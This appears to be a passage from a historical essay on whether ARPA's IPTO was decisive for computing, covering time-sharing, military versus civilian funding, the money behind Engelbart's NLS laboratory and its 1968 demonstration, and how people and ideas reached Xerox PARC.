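That is plausible for those five, but IPTO concentrated its money on a few places and could not have paid for fifty new departments. Fong lists seven universities where ARPA supported most or all of the computing research into the 1970s. Even if all seven owed their departments to IPTO, they would make up an eighth of the 1975 total. The NSF spread its money more widely. By 1970 it had committed $66 million to university computing centres, and between 1968 and 1970 it committed a further $12.3 million to training, new courses and teaching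 by computer.

Employers wanted trained people as well. By 1963, SDC had taught more than 10,000 employees to work on computer systems, and 6,000 of them had left for other organisations. American universities awarded 89 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1966 and 42,000 in 1986. With that many students coming, universities would have opened computer science departments no matter who paid for the research.

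IPTO probably had more influence on who taught in the new departments. American universities awarded only 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966, so professors were scarce, and IPTO's laboratories were among the few places that could train them. The National Research Council notes that IPTO did little to help graduates of these laboratories continue the same work elsewhere. It thinks this spread IPTO's methods faster, possibly unintentionally, because young researchers could not all stay at MIT or Stanford and took what they knew to other jobs. It is not known how many of the fifty new departments depended on these graduates. Without them, the departments would probably have started more slowly, with less experienced teachers, rather than not at all.

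### Time-sharing, with and without ARPA

The economic case for time-sharing was strong in the 1960s. A large computer's power rose roughly with the square of its price. If ten people pooled the money for ten small computers and bought one large one, it would in theory be about a hundred times as powerful as a small one, so each person's share would equal ten small machines. This gave universities and companies a reason to try time-sharing whether or not ARPA was interested.

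| System | In use | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| BBN's experiment on a small PDP-1 computer | About 1960 to 1962 | BBN, whose computer group lived largely on public and foundation contracts |
| MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System | 1961 | NSF or ONR, then ARPA from 1963 |
| SDC's system in Santa Monica | By about 1964 | ARPA |
| Dartmouth College's system | 1964 | NSF |
| Berkeley's Project Genie | By about 1964 | ARPA |
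| Multics, at MIT | 1969 | ARPA, with General Electric and Bell Laboratories as partners |
| Unix, at Bell Laboratories | From 1969 | AT&T |

The early MIT system ran on a large IBM computer before IPTO existed. The National Research Council says that an NSF grant paid for its design, whereas Licklider credited ONR. Either way, the funder was not ARPA. Licklider said that ARPA greatly increased the speed of the MIT work, but "we could never have started it and gotten it going". IPTO's historian, Norberg (1997), agrees in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, which lists time-sharing as a case where IPTO's researchers joined a development already under way and sped it up.

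Dartmouth is the best evidence that time-sharing did not need ARPA. John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz, two mathematicians there, wanted every undergraduate to be able to use a computer. With NSF support, they built a time-sharing system on General Electric machines and wrote a simple programming language, BASIC, for it. The system was working in 1964, and General Electric then sold time-sharing services based on it. By Kita's account, BBN had entered the same business in 1963 through a subsidiary called Telcomp. Project MAC began that year, so Telcomp can't have been a response to its results.

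Project MAC was ARPA's main contribution. IPTO gave MIT $25 million for it between 1963 and 1970. The researchers started with MIT's existing system, which had 24 terminals across the campus in 1964 and eventually 160, but could serve only 30 users at once. It was not powerful enough for their plans and did not keep users' data secure enough. In 1965 they began work on a successor, Multics, which eventually served 300 users at once. Multics let people share files while controlling who could see them, and it let a program run as though the computer had far more memory than it did.

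MIT had always bought from IBM, but it chose General Electric for Multics because General Electric was willing to modify its machines and IBM was not. According to the National Research Council, Project MAC's early results then convinced IBM and other manufacturers that they would have to offer time-sharing. One willing company may be enough in an industry with several large firms, so IBM's refusal, though often cited as proof, may not show that companies lacked vision. By 1967, twenty firms were competing to sell time-sharing services in a market worth $20 million.

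By Taylor's account, a smaller manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems (SDS), behaved even worse than IBM. Berkeley's researchers had modified one of its computers for time-sharing, and Taylor offered SDS the designs and software for free. Max Palevsky, the head of SDS, told him that time-sharing would not work and that the Berkeley people were "playing in a sandbox". Taylor threw him out. A few minutes later, one of Palevsky's staff came back, borrowed the terminal in Taylor's office for demonstrations, and found 19 customers ready to buy. SDS gave in, and Taylor says the machine became its most successful product. Taylor plainly disliked Palevsky, but he had no obvious reason to invent the 19 customers, since they weaken the case that ARPA was needed. If one employee could find that many buyers, a rival would probably have served them before long, but it would have lacked the working system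 that ARPA had paid for.

Bell Laboratories joined the Multics project as a partner but withdrew in 1969, once it realised that a commercial product was still many years away. Two of its researchers, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, had found Multics too complicated. Over the next five years, they and their colleagues wrote Unix, a much simpler operating system that ran on cheap minicomputers. Unix borrowed from Multics and has had far more descendants.

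Both sides can cite Unix as evidence. Its developers learned what a time-sharing system could do, and what they disliked about one, on a project that ARPA funded. But they wrote Unix at a private laboratory, Bell Laboratories, after it had withdrawn from that project. Bell Laboratories was also unusual for a company laboratory, because AT&T's telephone customers paid for much of its research through what amounted to a tax. The National Research Council notes that people often regard the work as "quasi-public" for that reason.

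Without ARPA, universities and businesses would still have had time-sharing by the middle of the 1960s, but on smaller systems. More ambitious systems would have come later, probably by a few years, because IBM and SDS acted only after somebody had shown them a working system or a list of customers.

### Why companies might refuse such research

The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999), the chapter of *Funding a Revolution* that draws conclusions, makes the most careful argument that companies would not have done IPTO's work. Its reasoning is that some research pays off too far in the future, and too uncertainly, for a company to wait, and that other research is so fundamental that anyone can use the results, so the company that pays for it cannot keep the benefits to itself.

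An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose a project costs $1 million and will produce benefits worth $10 million in fifteen years. If people discount the future at 10 per cent a year, those benefits are worth about $2.4 million today, so the project is worth doing. But a company that can keep only a quarter of the benefits would get back about $600,000 in today's terms, and it reasonably turns the project down because its shareholders would lose money.

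Artificial intelligence is the National Research Council's main example. IBM and AT&T both set up small research programmes in the 1950s. Both companies cut back and moved towards practical topics such as speech recognition when they saw that the fundamental work might produce nothing to sell for more than ten years. Federal agencies, above all ARPA, kept funding the research, and in the mid-1970s companies began to build products based on the results. General Electric and a few other companies made a similar start on virtual reality after Sutherland's early work, but soon concluded that products were many years away.

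These companies had the chance to do this research and stopped, but that doesn't prove they would have stopped without ARPA. ARPA was paying for most of the fundamental work on artificial intelligence, and a company might reasonably leave a subject to a funder who publishes the results. The government was sometimes impatient too, cutting research on machine translation when early progress disappointed and, for a time, research on speech recognition, one of the topics the companies had thought worth keeping.

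Companies also did more fundamental work than the argument predicts. Bell Laboratories paid for about three-quarters of its transistor research in the 1950s, and the Department of Defense paid for the rest. IBM opened a research centre in 1961 under a director who had come from ONR and emphasised basic research. IBM also proposed RISC, a way of making processors faster by simplifying their instructions, though Norberg credits Berkeley, Stanford and two young companies, with government help, for bringing it into practice. The National Research Council similarly reports that relational databases, the standard way of storing business records, began in corporate laboratories and spread beyond them with the help of federal money.

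AT&T and IBM were so dominant that they could expect to keep an unusually large share of the value of their discoveries, so the theory predicts that they would do more basic research than other firms. The theory explains an ordinary computer maker like SDS better than AT&T or IBM.

The report's method is a larger problem. The National Research Council says openly that it shows the effects of federal funding "by select examples", and these include the Internet, time-sharing, relational databases and the personal computer, all of them successes. It also wrote the history partly to advise on designing future federal programmes, which assumes there should be some. It calls measuring the benefits "a difficult, if not impossible, task", and adds that projects people regard as failures often teach valuable lessons. That is true, but if failures also count as benefits, it is hard to say what evidence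 could count against the funding.

IPTO had failures and disappointments. The biggest item in its first budget was the SDC contract, but Licklider was unimpressed by some of the work, because SDC was using one of the country's most powerful computers for batch processing. He trimmed the contract and pushed SDC towards time-sharing. He also inherited a plan for institutes where behavioural scientists would share equipment, but the plan failed because the scientists did not want to move. He hoped to build up a research centre in Texas or the Midwest but never got round to it. ARPA tried a couple of times after he left.

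ILLIAC IV was a more expensive disappointment. The University of Illinois designed this computer for IPTO, with many processors working on one problem at once. The design had 256 processors, but Burroughs built only 64, years late and far over budget. Norberg still lists ILLIAC IV among the office's achievements, as the first large machine of its type, and it influenced later designs.

IPTO's enthusiasm for time-sharing may also have held back other approaches. Wesley Clark, who designed the TX-2, had opposed time-sharing in an MIT study group in 1960 because a shared computer at the time could not give each user a responsive graphical screen. He wanted to give people small machines of their own. IPTO had most of the money and put eight of its first nine grants into time-sharing, which left people with a different approach fewer places to go for funding. Clark was right about where computing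 was heading, though in 1963 a computer for each person would have been far too expensive for most laboratories.

### Whether the money had to be military

*The Closed World* (1996), by the historian Paul Edwards, makes the best-known case that military aims shaped computing. Edwards describes this influence as a "mutual orientation" rather than as generals choosing the projects. Researchers who needed money thought up military uses for their ideas, and in doing so changed both what the military wanted and their own work.

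One of his main examples is Whirlwind, an MIT computer that began in 1944 as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. Its leader, Jay Forrester, turned it into a general-purpose machine that could respond to events as they happened. The estimated cost rose from $875,000 for the whole programme to almost $3 million for the computer alone by 1947, and ONR planned to cut the annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000. The Air Force rescued Whirlwind because it needed such a computer for air defence, and the design became the basis of SAGE. SAGE's operators watched aircraft on screens and selected them with light pens more than a decade before the Alto.

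Licklider also had a background in military research, having worked on air-defence displays at Lincoln Laboratory. Kita found a 1957 manuscript among Licklider's papers, called "The Truly SAGE System", that reimagined the air-defence network as a system to help people think. This supports Edwards, since the best-known vision of peaceful interactive computing began as a variation on a military one.

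The people who ran IPTO remembered things differently. Ruina, according to the National Research Council, valued scientific merit above immediate military usefulness. Licklider said he got Pentagon officials to say "interactive computing" instead of "command and control" whenever he could. Roberts avoided military systems for most of his career and thought they looked "so primitive" that he paid them little attention. Taylor wanted a network mainly to connect the communities that had formed around each time-shared computer. But in the Computer History Museum's *Interview of Robert William “Bob” Taylor* (2010), which dates from 1988, he recalled also giving ARPA's director a military argument, that a network might keep working when parts of it failed, which would interest the Defense Department.

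Such recollections come from people looking back after twenty years or more on work they were proud of, and a researcher can serve a military purpose without thinking about it. DARPA's own history places Project MAC within command-and-control research, and Norberg writes that IPTO chose its programmes to solve problems in that field. But documents from the time partly support the recollections. Kita found that the 1961 defence study that led to IPTO never mentioned time-sharing, which Licklider then made his priority. He justified it to the Pentagon mostly on grounds of cost, which was an odd argument when the military was prepared to spend billions on such systems.

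Most likely, military needs influenced computing mainly in the 1950s, through Whirlwind and SAGE, and IPTO then let researchers pursue the ideas as they wanted. If so, most of the military influence would have existed without IPTO. Ken Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind, would still have founded Digital Equipment Corporation, which made BBN's PDP-1, and IBM would still have earned more than $500 million from building SAGE's computers.

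Among civilian agencies, the NSF was the obvious candidate to supply the same money, and it had backed Dartmouth and perhaps the first MIT system. But it spent most of its computing money on equipment for scientists in other fields. In 1967 its new computing office spent $11.3 million of its $12.8 million budget on university computing services. The remaining $1.5 million was a tenth of what IPTO had received two years earlier.

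The NSF also worked under different rules. It sent proposals to outside reviewers, which suited individual researchers better than large teams, and it had to consider spreading money around the country. IPTO could give MIT $25 million without worrying about objections from states like Nebraska. Taylor recalled getting about $1 million for the ARPANET after a conversation of perhaps fifteen minutes, because ARPA's director could take it from another programme. A civilian agency could in principle work like this, but it would have needed a large budget for other work that it could draw on, and limited scrutiny from Congress.

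NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded computing that served their own missions. At NASA, Taylor funded research on flight controls, displays and simulation, and some of the money went to Engelbart. The NIH supported the LINC, a small computer that Clark designed for biomedical laboratories. Taylor called it "in some sense, the first personal computer". According to Roberts, Clark left Lincoln Laboratory after it refused to let his group bring in a cat for research on the brain. The NIH thus supported one of the earliest single-user computers after a defence laboratory had lost interest in its designer's plans.

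Civilian funding grew later. Between 1976 and 1995 the Department of Defense supplied about 60 per cent of federal funding for computer science research and the NSF about 20 per cent, but for most of that time the NSF provided 40 to 45 per cent of the funding for basic research. A civilian agency could evidently support fundamental computer science once the subject was established. Nobody knows whether it would have done so on IPTO's scale in 1963, when the subject barely existed.

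ARPA may have kept other agencies' computing budgets smaller. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that officials could cite his budget as a reason not to give ONR more money for computing and to "let ARPA do it". He thought ONR and the Air Force also gained, because they helped spend ARPA's money. But if ARPA had stayed out of computing in 1962, ONR would have had a stronger claim to a larger budget, and it already knew many of the same researchers. The most likely replacement for ARPA's money was therefore other military money, in smaller amounts and with more people to convince.

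## Tracing the money behind Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart had money from SRI and the Air Force before ARPA gave him any, and he had his main idea before any of the three paid him. His laboratory is therefore a good case for studying what ARPA's support added. Later accounts disagree about who paid first and who paid for the 1968 public demonstration, but the laboratory's own reports usually name the contract that funded each piece of work.

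### The idea and the search for a backer

Early in 1951, by his own account, Engelbart pictured himself at a large screen, working on documents that mixed text and diagrams, while other people worked at screens attached to the same computer. He was then an electrical engineer at the Ames laboratory in California, which later became part of NASA. He knew that a machine could draw on a screen because he had serviced radar consoles in the Navy. He told this story in a 1986 memoir, which appears in Irby's *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*.

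Engelbart's papers support the main point of the memory, which is weak evidence because it is 35 years old. MouseSite's *Engelbart Papers*, an annotated list of documents from his archive at Stanford, includes an August 1961 proposal for a personal "work station" with a keyboard, a printer and a screen that could show nearly a full page of text or drawings. The work station would share a computer with other users. IPTO opened fourteen months later, so ARPA's money cannot explain the idea, although the armed services had some part in it through the radar.

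Finding a backer took much longer. Engelbart went to Berkeley for a doctorate but decided that the university would not accept interactive computing as a subject, so he worked on electronic components that used ionised gas. A venture to develop such components attracted backers. In Stanford University's oral history *Douglas Engelbart*, he recalled that the price of a competing transistor fell from $75 to $30 in a year, and that his backers then hired SRI to assess whether the work was worth continuing. Investors would evidently fund a component that looked likely to compete, since components had obvious customers.

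Engelbart joined SRI in 1957. He never expected companies to pay for his larger idea, and wrote that nobody could expect to find "financial, production, or marketing vice-presidents interested in the crusade". But in 1960 he planned a talk to the American Documentation Institute, a society for specialists in storing and finding documents, partly because possible sponsors would be in the audience. He remembered getting no response. In August 1961 he proposed that many organisations share the cost of his programme and benefit from the results. Companies could have joined, but none appears among the sponsors SRI listed in its reports of 1963 and 1967.

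It is unclear whether companies turned Engelbart down, and he may hardly have asked them. MouseSite's list of his proposals is only a selection, but it includes several to the Air Force and none to a named company. Some government agencies did refuse him. One sent a team of experts to see him in 1961, then turned him down because it thought Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computing for him to hire good programmers.

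### Who paid first

In its own history, DARPA credits itself and the Air Force with getting NLS started. Engelbart recalled in his memoir that an Air Force grant came first, in 1959, and that SRI added money from 1960. The best evidence is *Research on Computer Augmented Information Management*, a November 1963 report by Charles Bourne, who was working in the programme at the time. Bourne (1963) wrote that SRI had supported the work since 1959, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research since March 1961, and ARPA since March 1963.

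Engelbart probably conflated two Air Force grants. MouseSite lists a 1959 progress report to the same Air Force office, but that report concerns a survey of ways to build computer circuits. His proposal to study "augmenting" the human intellect dates from December 1960 and led to the contract of March 1961. SRI therefore paid for this work before the Air Force did. But SRI was a non-profit institute, so its decision is weak evidence of what a company with shareholders would have done.

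The table combines Bourne's list, the list in the foreword to *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (Engelbart, English and Rulifson, 1967), and later reports and recollections.

| Period | Who paid | People or money | What the money paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1959 | SRI | No figure | Planning, some equipment and an early text system |
| From March 1961 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | One person | The 1962 report |
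| From March 1963 | ARPA | About five people, plus a computer | Computer aids for programmers |
| From May 1963 | Air Force Electronic Systems Division | About two and a half people | Filing and searching documents by computer |
| By 1965 | NASA | No figure | The comparison of pointing devices |
| 1966 to 1968 | NASA and ARPA | No figure | NLS, at first with a single screen |
| 1968 to 1970 | ARPA, through an Air Force centre | $1,515,222 | A shared computer and tools for managers |
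| To 1977 | ARPA and the Air Force | About 45 people by 1976 | NLS as a service, increasingly for tasks that others set |

The Air Force's one-person grant paid for *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), which set out the plan for the work that followed. Engelbart argued that a person solves problems as part of a system that includes their tools, language and working methods. A better tool helps only a little if people keep working in the old way, so he wanted to develop tools and methods together. He thought the computer was the most promising tool because it could handle any symbols a person used in thinking, including words.

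The report also helped Engelbart raise money. He had it ready, with a proposal, when Licklider arrived at ARPA in late 1962, and he left a copy with Robert Taylor, who was then at NASA. A small military grant was enough to develop the idea on paper and present it to larger funders, but building the system cost far more. By late 1963 outside sponsors were paying for about eight and a half positions. ARPA paid for five of them and supplied the main computer.

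Licklider had insisted on that computer, which was in Santa Monica, over 300 miles away. The work went slowly. In Bourne's part, which the Air Force paid for, the test file contained seven memos and reports after five months. Another fifty had failed the program's own checks, and the complete system arrived too late for much testing. At SRI, a small computer that cost well over $100,000 managed the connection, and after a crash somebody had to reload its program from paper tape. Licklider was willing to continue, but he could not offer enough to pay for both a small research staff and a computer they could use interactively.

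### NASA and the mouse

Taylor then offered NASA money that Engelbart had not expected, and Engelbart said it saved the programme from extinction. A separate NASA contract paid for research on controlling what appeared on the screen. Engelbart and his colleagues had to decide how a user should point at a word. Engineers at the time argued about light pens, which the user holds up to the screen, and tracking balls, but had not settled which was best for someone who edited text for much of the day.

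Engelbart's daughter, Christina Engelbart, writes in *A Lifetime Pursuit* that he had thought of the mouse several years before and suggested it, with a few sketches, to make the tests more complete. Bill English, the group's chief engineer, built it in 1964 and organised the comparison. The first mouse was a wooden box on two wheels set at right angles. As the user rolled it across the desk, one wheel measured sideways movement and the other measured movement forwards and back. Each wheel turned a variable resistor, and the computer read the two resistors to work out where to move a mark on the screen.

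The group attached the candidate devices to its one workstation and used the computer to run the tests. It measured how quickly and accurately people selected things on the screen, and added a penalty for the time needed to correct a wrong selection. English, Engelbart and Bonnie Huddart reported the results to NASA in July 1965, in a paper listed in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*. By Engelbart's account, the mouse consistently beat the others. The group left the other devices connected for some months so that people could choose, and removed them when everybody chose the mouse. It also tried a control that the user moved with a knee, and another that followed the user's nose as the head turned and nodded. Both left the hands free for typing but gave people muscle cramps.

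These tests suited the group's own purposes, and they do not show that the mouse was best for drawing or for people who used a computer once a week. Because NASA, a civilian agency, funded them, the mouse depended less on military money than any other part of Engelbart's work. But NASA was adding to a laboratory that already existed. Bourne recorded that ARPA and SRI had paid for the first workstation, which provided the screen the mouse needed.

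The NASA money was also less independent of ARPA than it looks, because Taylor moved to ARPA in 1965 and soon ran IPTO. Engelbart's programme survived because a few officials liked it, including Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson at the Air Force, Licklider, and Taylor. If Taylor had worked elsewhere in 1964, the laboratory might have closed, even with ARPA's support.

### What ARPA's larger grants bought

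From 1966, NASA and ARPA jointly paid for a two-year project to develop NLS. The whole group had to share one screen, an arrangement Engelbart called unsatisfactory in his final report on the project, *Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1969). ARPA then provided more money so that several people could work at once. The group spent the next eighteen months adapting its software to an SDS 940, the time-sharing computer that came out of ARPA's project at Berkeley.

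NLS stored text as short numbered statements arranged like an outline. To add a statement, the user typed "is", for "insert statement", pointed with the mouse to where it should go, and typed the text. The user could hide everything except the main headings, or point at a name in the text and jump to the statement it referred to, much as people now follow a link. The user could also type letters with the left hand by pressing combinations of five keys, so the right hand could stay on the mouse.

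Engelbart's group wrote its programs and reports in NLS and used what it learned to improve the system, a method he called bootstrapping. The researchers were experienced users, but not typical ones. They assumed that people would train to use NLS and spend much of their working day on it, and they chose not to make simplicity a goal.

The largest contract with a known value ran from April 1968 to April 1970 and was worth $1,515,222. *Study for the Development of Computer Augmented Management Techniques* (Engelbart, English and Evans, 1969) reported on the contract's first year. The cover names the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, which managed the contract, but identifies ARPA as the sponsor. Someone who sorted the laboratory's reports by the name on the cover would therefore credit the Air Force with ARPA's money, although the Rome centre also contributed its own funds to the laboratory.

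The group had 19 staff in March 1969 and planned to grow to 29, which probably explains why some histories say it had about 30 by then. It used six screens, and its computer could support no more than six or seven people using NLS. Two vacuum-tube display generators kept one and a half people busy with repairs.

The contract came to about $760,000 a year, which by Fong's figures was less than 3 per cent of IPTO's spending around 1970. That was a lot of money for six screens, but a large computer company could have afforded a laboratory like Engelbart's, and IBM, with its earnings from SAGE, could have done so easily. Such a company would have found it much harder to justify the cost, because no customer could yet afford the resulting system.

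### The demonstration of 9 December 1968

Engelbart thought that too few people understood what his group was doing, so he applied for a special session at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. The 90-minute presentation took a month of intensive preparation. Engelbart sat on the stage with a keyboard, a mouse and the five-key set, and controlled the computer in Menlo Park, about 30 miles away, over a telephone line. Two leased microwave links carried television pictures from the laboratory through antennas on a truck in the hills. A projector showed the audience his screen, his face and his hands, and English mixed the pictures from the back of the hall.

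Engelbart made a shopping list and sorted it into categories, then showed how the mouse worked. Jeff Rulifson explained the software from the laboratory. Bill Paxton, also in Menlo Park, appeared in a corner of the screen and worked on the same text as Engelbart while they talked.

The credits in *Doug's 1968 Demo* (Engelbart and English, 1968) name ARPA, NASA and the Rome centre as joint sponsors. They sponsored the research but did not necessarily pay for the demonstration. Three months later, Engelbart and his colleagues wrote in their report on the Rome contract that the centre had not funded it. In his memoir, Engelbart said that he had used research money, and that officials at ARPA and NASA "effectively had to say, 'Don't tell me!'" because a failure would have caused trouble. ARPA and NASA most likely paid for the bulk of it out of grants for other work, without formally approving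 the expense. A company's research manager might have done the same, but Engelbart took this risk with public money.

Engelbart also relied on favours. He remembered renting the projector, but according to the 1968 credits NASA's Ames laboratory lent it, and according to the contract report a different NASA centre did. Herman Miller, the office furniture company, designed and built the console in time for the show. Stewart Brand, who was working on the first *Whole Earth Catalog*, operated a camera.

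Estimates of the audience have grown over the years. Engelbart and his colleagues estimated 800 in their 1969 report. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *The Demo* gives about 1,000, and its *Doug's Great Demo* gives about 2,000. The highest figure may have come from the hall's 2,000 chairs or from the group's estimate that 2,000 people came to its open house over the following two days. The earliest estimate is the most believable, especially because the group had no reason to understate its audience.

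### What companies did next

The audience was enthusiastic, and 1,500 people signed the register at the open house. Engelbart expected everyone would soon want a system like his. "Well, it didn't happen," he wrote. His group's report on the results mentions newspaper coverage, interest from the professional press and an award at a lunch, but no offer from a company. The group sent all three of its proposals for expansion that year to ARPA, including one to raise the number of NLS users its computer could support from six to thirty.

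Some companies showed interest. Herman Miller continued to experiment with furniture for computer users, and from 1970 Xerox hired several of Engelbart's best people for PARC. But no large computer manufacturer is known to have offered to fund his programme or sell NLS. This is evidence that companies were behind, because they could hardly have been unaware of NLS after 1968, when hundreds of computer professionals saw a working system demonstrated. Public money had also already paid for the riskiest stage of its development.

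But researchers who did not have to make a profit were not much keener on NLS. When ARPA began connecting its laboratories through the ARPANET, Engelbart volunteered to run an information centre for the network, hoping it would lead the other laboratories to adopt NLS. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) uses the group's internal messages to trace what went wrong. Other sites preferred simpler e-mail programs. Richard Watson, who worked for Engelbart, reported in January 1972 that people at a network meeting had treated the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke". In 1973 he admitted that the information centre often came second to Engelbart's wider aims and that NLS had never been designed for many of the centre's tasks.

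The laboratory had personal troubles too. Engelbart divided his staff into discussion groups with compulsory weekly meetings, and he offered to pay half the cost of a controversial self-improvement course. Bardini and Friedewald attribute much of the collapse to these episodes, but their account of the course relies heavily on a lightly fictionalised version by a former colleague. The office messages are better evidence, and they show that NLS had trouble winning users whatever the mood in the laboratory.

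Bardini and Friedewald date the end of ARPA's funding to 1974, whereas Engelbart remembered significant support from ARPA and the Air Force until 1977. The dates can be reconciled, because Engelbart added that from 1974 the money went increasingly to applications that other organisations wanted, and that his own line of research "virtually stopped". ARPA had waited about eleven years, longer than most companies would have, but it too eventually wanted usable results.

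SRI decided in 1977 that a research institute was the wrong place for a large computer service. It advertised for buyers, talked to several and chose Tymshare, a time-sharing company in Cupertino. Tymshare already knew the system because it had won a competition to supply the computer on which Engelbart's group offered NLS to customers, mainly in the Defense Department. Tymshare renamed NLS "Augment" and sold it as part of its office services. According to Christina Engelbart, the company moved the team from research to commercial work and cut a programme her father considered essential, on how organisations could change their methods. McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft maker, acquired Tymshare in 1984.

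The sale fits the argument that companies enter a field after the government has paid for the years when success was uncertain. Tymshare bought a system with existing customers and had no interest in continuing the research behind it. But Tymshare was a service company buying a project in decline, so its choices in 1977 are weak evidence of what IBM or Xerox might have started ten years earlier.

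### How far one laboratory can settle the question

Without ARPA, Engelbart would probably still have written his 1962 report, since SRI and the Air Force paid for it. But he could hardly have built NLS for several users by 1968, because ARPA provided the extra money that let the group move beyond a single screen. Without any public money, he would have had only SRI's internal funds. His memoir suggests that these covered the shortfall on a small grant, and a computer would have cost far more.

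This shows how much Engelbart needed government money, but other people could have built something similar. Historians study companies' neglect of Engelbart because he turned out to be right, but at the time companies had no easy way to tell him from the many other people with ambitious plans for computers. His failure to find a private backer in the 1960s does not show that he would have failed in the 1970s, when the same equipment would have cost much less.

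Engelbart had counted on falling prices from the start. He chose expensive screens because he thought that learning to use them well would take years and that "the prices would be down considerably" by then. The expected fall in prices gave companies a reason to wait until customers could afford the machines, or to start their own research a few years later. His group's *Advanced Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1970) concluded that such systems would "undoubtedly" come into wide use.

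## Tracing the people and ideas behind Xerox PARC

Engelbart's ideas reached private industry mainly through Xerox PARC, which hired about a dozen people from his group. Both sides of the debate treat PARC as their best example, because Xerox paid for the Alto but most of its designers had trained on ARPA-funded projects.

### What Xerox paid for

In late 1969 Xerox's chairman, Peter McColough, told a meeting of financial analysts in New York that the company would develop "the architecture of information". He credited the phrase to his speechwriter, who later said that neither of them had a specific meaning in mind. The story comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), based on interviews with PARC's staff. Jack Goldman, Xerox's head of research, had a more practical reason for wanting a laboratory. Xerox had just bought Scientific Data Systems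 (SDS), the computer maker whose head had told Taylor that time-sharing would not work, and Goldman thought a company in the computer business ought to do computer research.

Xerox's copier business paid for PARC. In *Personal Distributed Computing* (1988), Butler Lampson, one of the Alto's main designers, described Xerox as a large and prosperous company whose copier business seemed unlikely to be growing fast by the 1980s. Xerox therefore had the money to look for a new business and a reason to start early. Lampson called the research budget generous and said that George Pake, the physicist who ran PARC, left the researchers free of interference from the rest of the company.

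The cost of the Altos gives an idea of the scale of Xerox's investment. Taylor told the Computer History Museum in 2008 that Xerox had built between 4,000 and 5,000, but a note to the interview gives Charles Thacker's estimate of about 60 of the first design and 1,500 of a later one. Thacker, who designed the hardware, is easier to believe. He also said that the first machine cost Xerox $12,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Alto I CPU with monitor, mouse, keyboard and 5-key chording keyset*, whereas Fong puts the cost at more than $16,000 each. At those prices and by Thacker's count, Xerox spent somewhere between $19 million and $25 million on the machines, not including salaries. IPTO gave MIT $25 million for all of Project MAC.

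An existing budget paid for the first few Altos. In September 1972, Lampson and Thacker asked Alan Kay, who led a group in another of PARC's laboratories, whether he had any money. Kay had about $250,000 set aside for small commercial computers and agreed to spend it on theirs. In December, Lampson's *Why Alto* (1972) asked Xerox for the funds to build more. ARPA had no part in either decision.

PARC benefited from public money in other ways. Its first large computer ran Tenex, an operating system BBN had written under an ARPA contract, so Xerox did not have to pay for a new one. PARC's researchers also used the ARPANET, and two came from BBN with programming tools it had been developing for ARPA's laboratories.

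### Taylor and the people he hired

Pake needed somebody who knew the leading computer scientists, and Wesley Clark, the designer of the TX-2, suggested Taylor. Taylor had trained as a psychologist at the University of Texas, where he refused to put the data for his master's thesis on punched cards and used a desk calculator instead. About a year later, while working on a missile for a defence company, he read Licklider's 1960 article "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which proposed that people and computers should work as partners. By his account, he decided then what he would do with his life. IPTO did not exist yet, so ARPA cannot take credit for his enthusiasm. But he learned who was good at building interactive computers while working at IPTO from 1965 to 1969.

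Taylor left ARPA for the University of Utah, partly because the Vietnam War had depressed him. When Pake called, PARC's computer group was meant to do research in support of SDS. Taylor remembered replying that nobody any good would work there because SDS had never invested in research. He also remembered saying that Xerox should bring computers into the office instead. McColough's speech suggests that Xerox was already thinking beyond SDS, so Taylor may have taken more credit than he deserved. Pake wanted a laboratory head with a doctorate, which Taylor lacked, so Taylor recruited Jerome Elkind from BBN to hold the title and did much of the hiring himself.

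Taylor looked for researchers first among the people whose work he had funded. In *Personal Distributed Computing*, a companion to Lampson's paper that covers the Alto's hardware, Thacker writes that Taylor assembled about fifteen researchers in the first year, from MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Utah and a failed company called the Berkeley Computer Corporation.

Taylor had helped create the Utah group. In 1966 David Evans, who had helped direct Project Genie at Berkeley, moved to Utah to run its computer science department and asked ARPA for support. Taylor suggested a centre of excellence in computer graphics, funded by a type of grant he copied from ARPA's materials science programme. Fong puts the award at $5 million. Sutherland joined the faculty two years later. Kay was one of Evans's first graduate students, and Evans gave him Sutherland's thesis to read at their first meeting. In his own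 1969 thesis, Kay described a small computer for one person. He later imagined a portable version the size of a notebook, the Dynabook, which children could use for writing, drawing and music.

Taylor hired Bill English, who had built the first mouse, from Engelbart's laboratory by offering him the chance to reproduce NLS "or something like it" at PARC. English's version, called POLOS, divided the work of an office among a dozen small computers, with one for editing and another for filing. By the time POLOS worked, Altos had spread through the building, and PARC shut the project down. IEEE Spectrum found that former researchers named POLOS as a failure more often than any other PARC project. POLOS was PARC's most direct continuation of ARPA's work, whereas the successful Alto drew on several sources.

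### From Project Genie to the Alto

IPTO supported Project Genie at Berkeley from 1963. The researchers used ARPA's money to buy an SDS 930, an ordinary commercial computer, at full price. They removed some of its hardware and added circuits to keep one user's program from interfering with another's, then wrote a time-sharing system for it.

When SDS finally agreed to sell the result as the SDS 940, it changed its factory as little as possible. According to Taylor, workers built and tested a complete 930, then moved it to another production line and altered it. An outside contractor prepared the software. BBN, Tymshare and an investment firm bought 940s.

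The 940 was also the main reason Xerox bought SDS, according to IEEE Spectrum. If so, ARPA contributed to PARC both by training some of its engineers and by helping to bring Xerox into computing, which led Goldman to ask for a laboratory. But if Xerox was determined to make computers, it could have bought another manufacturer, so the training is the stronger connection.

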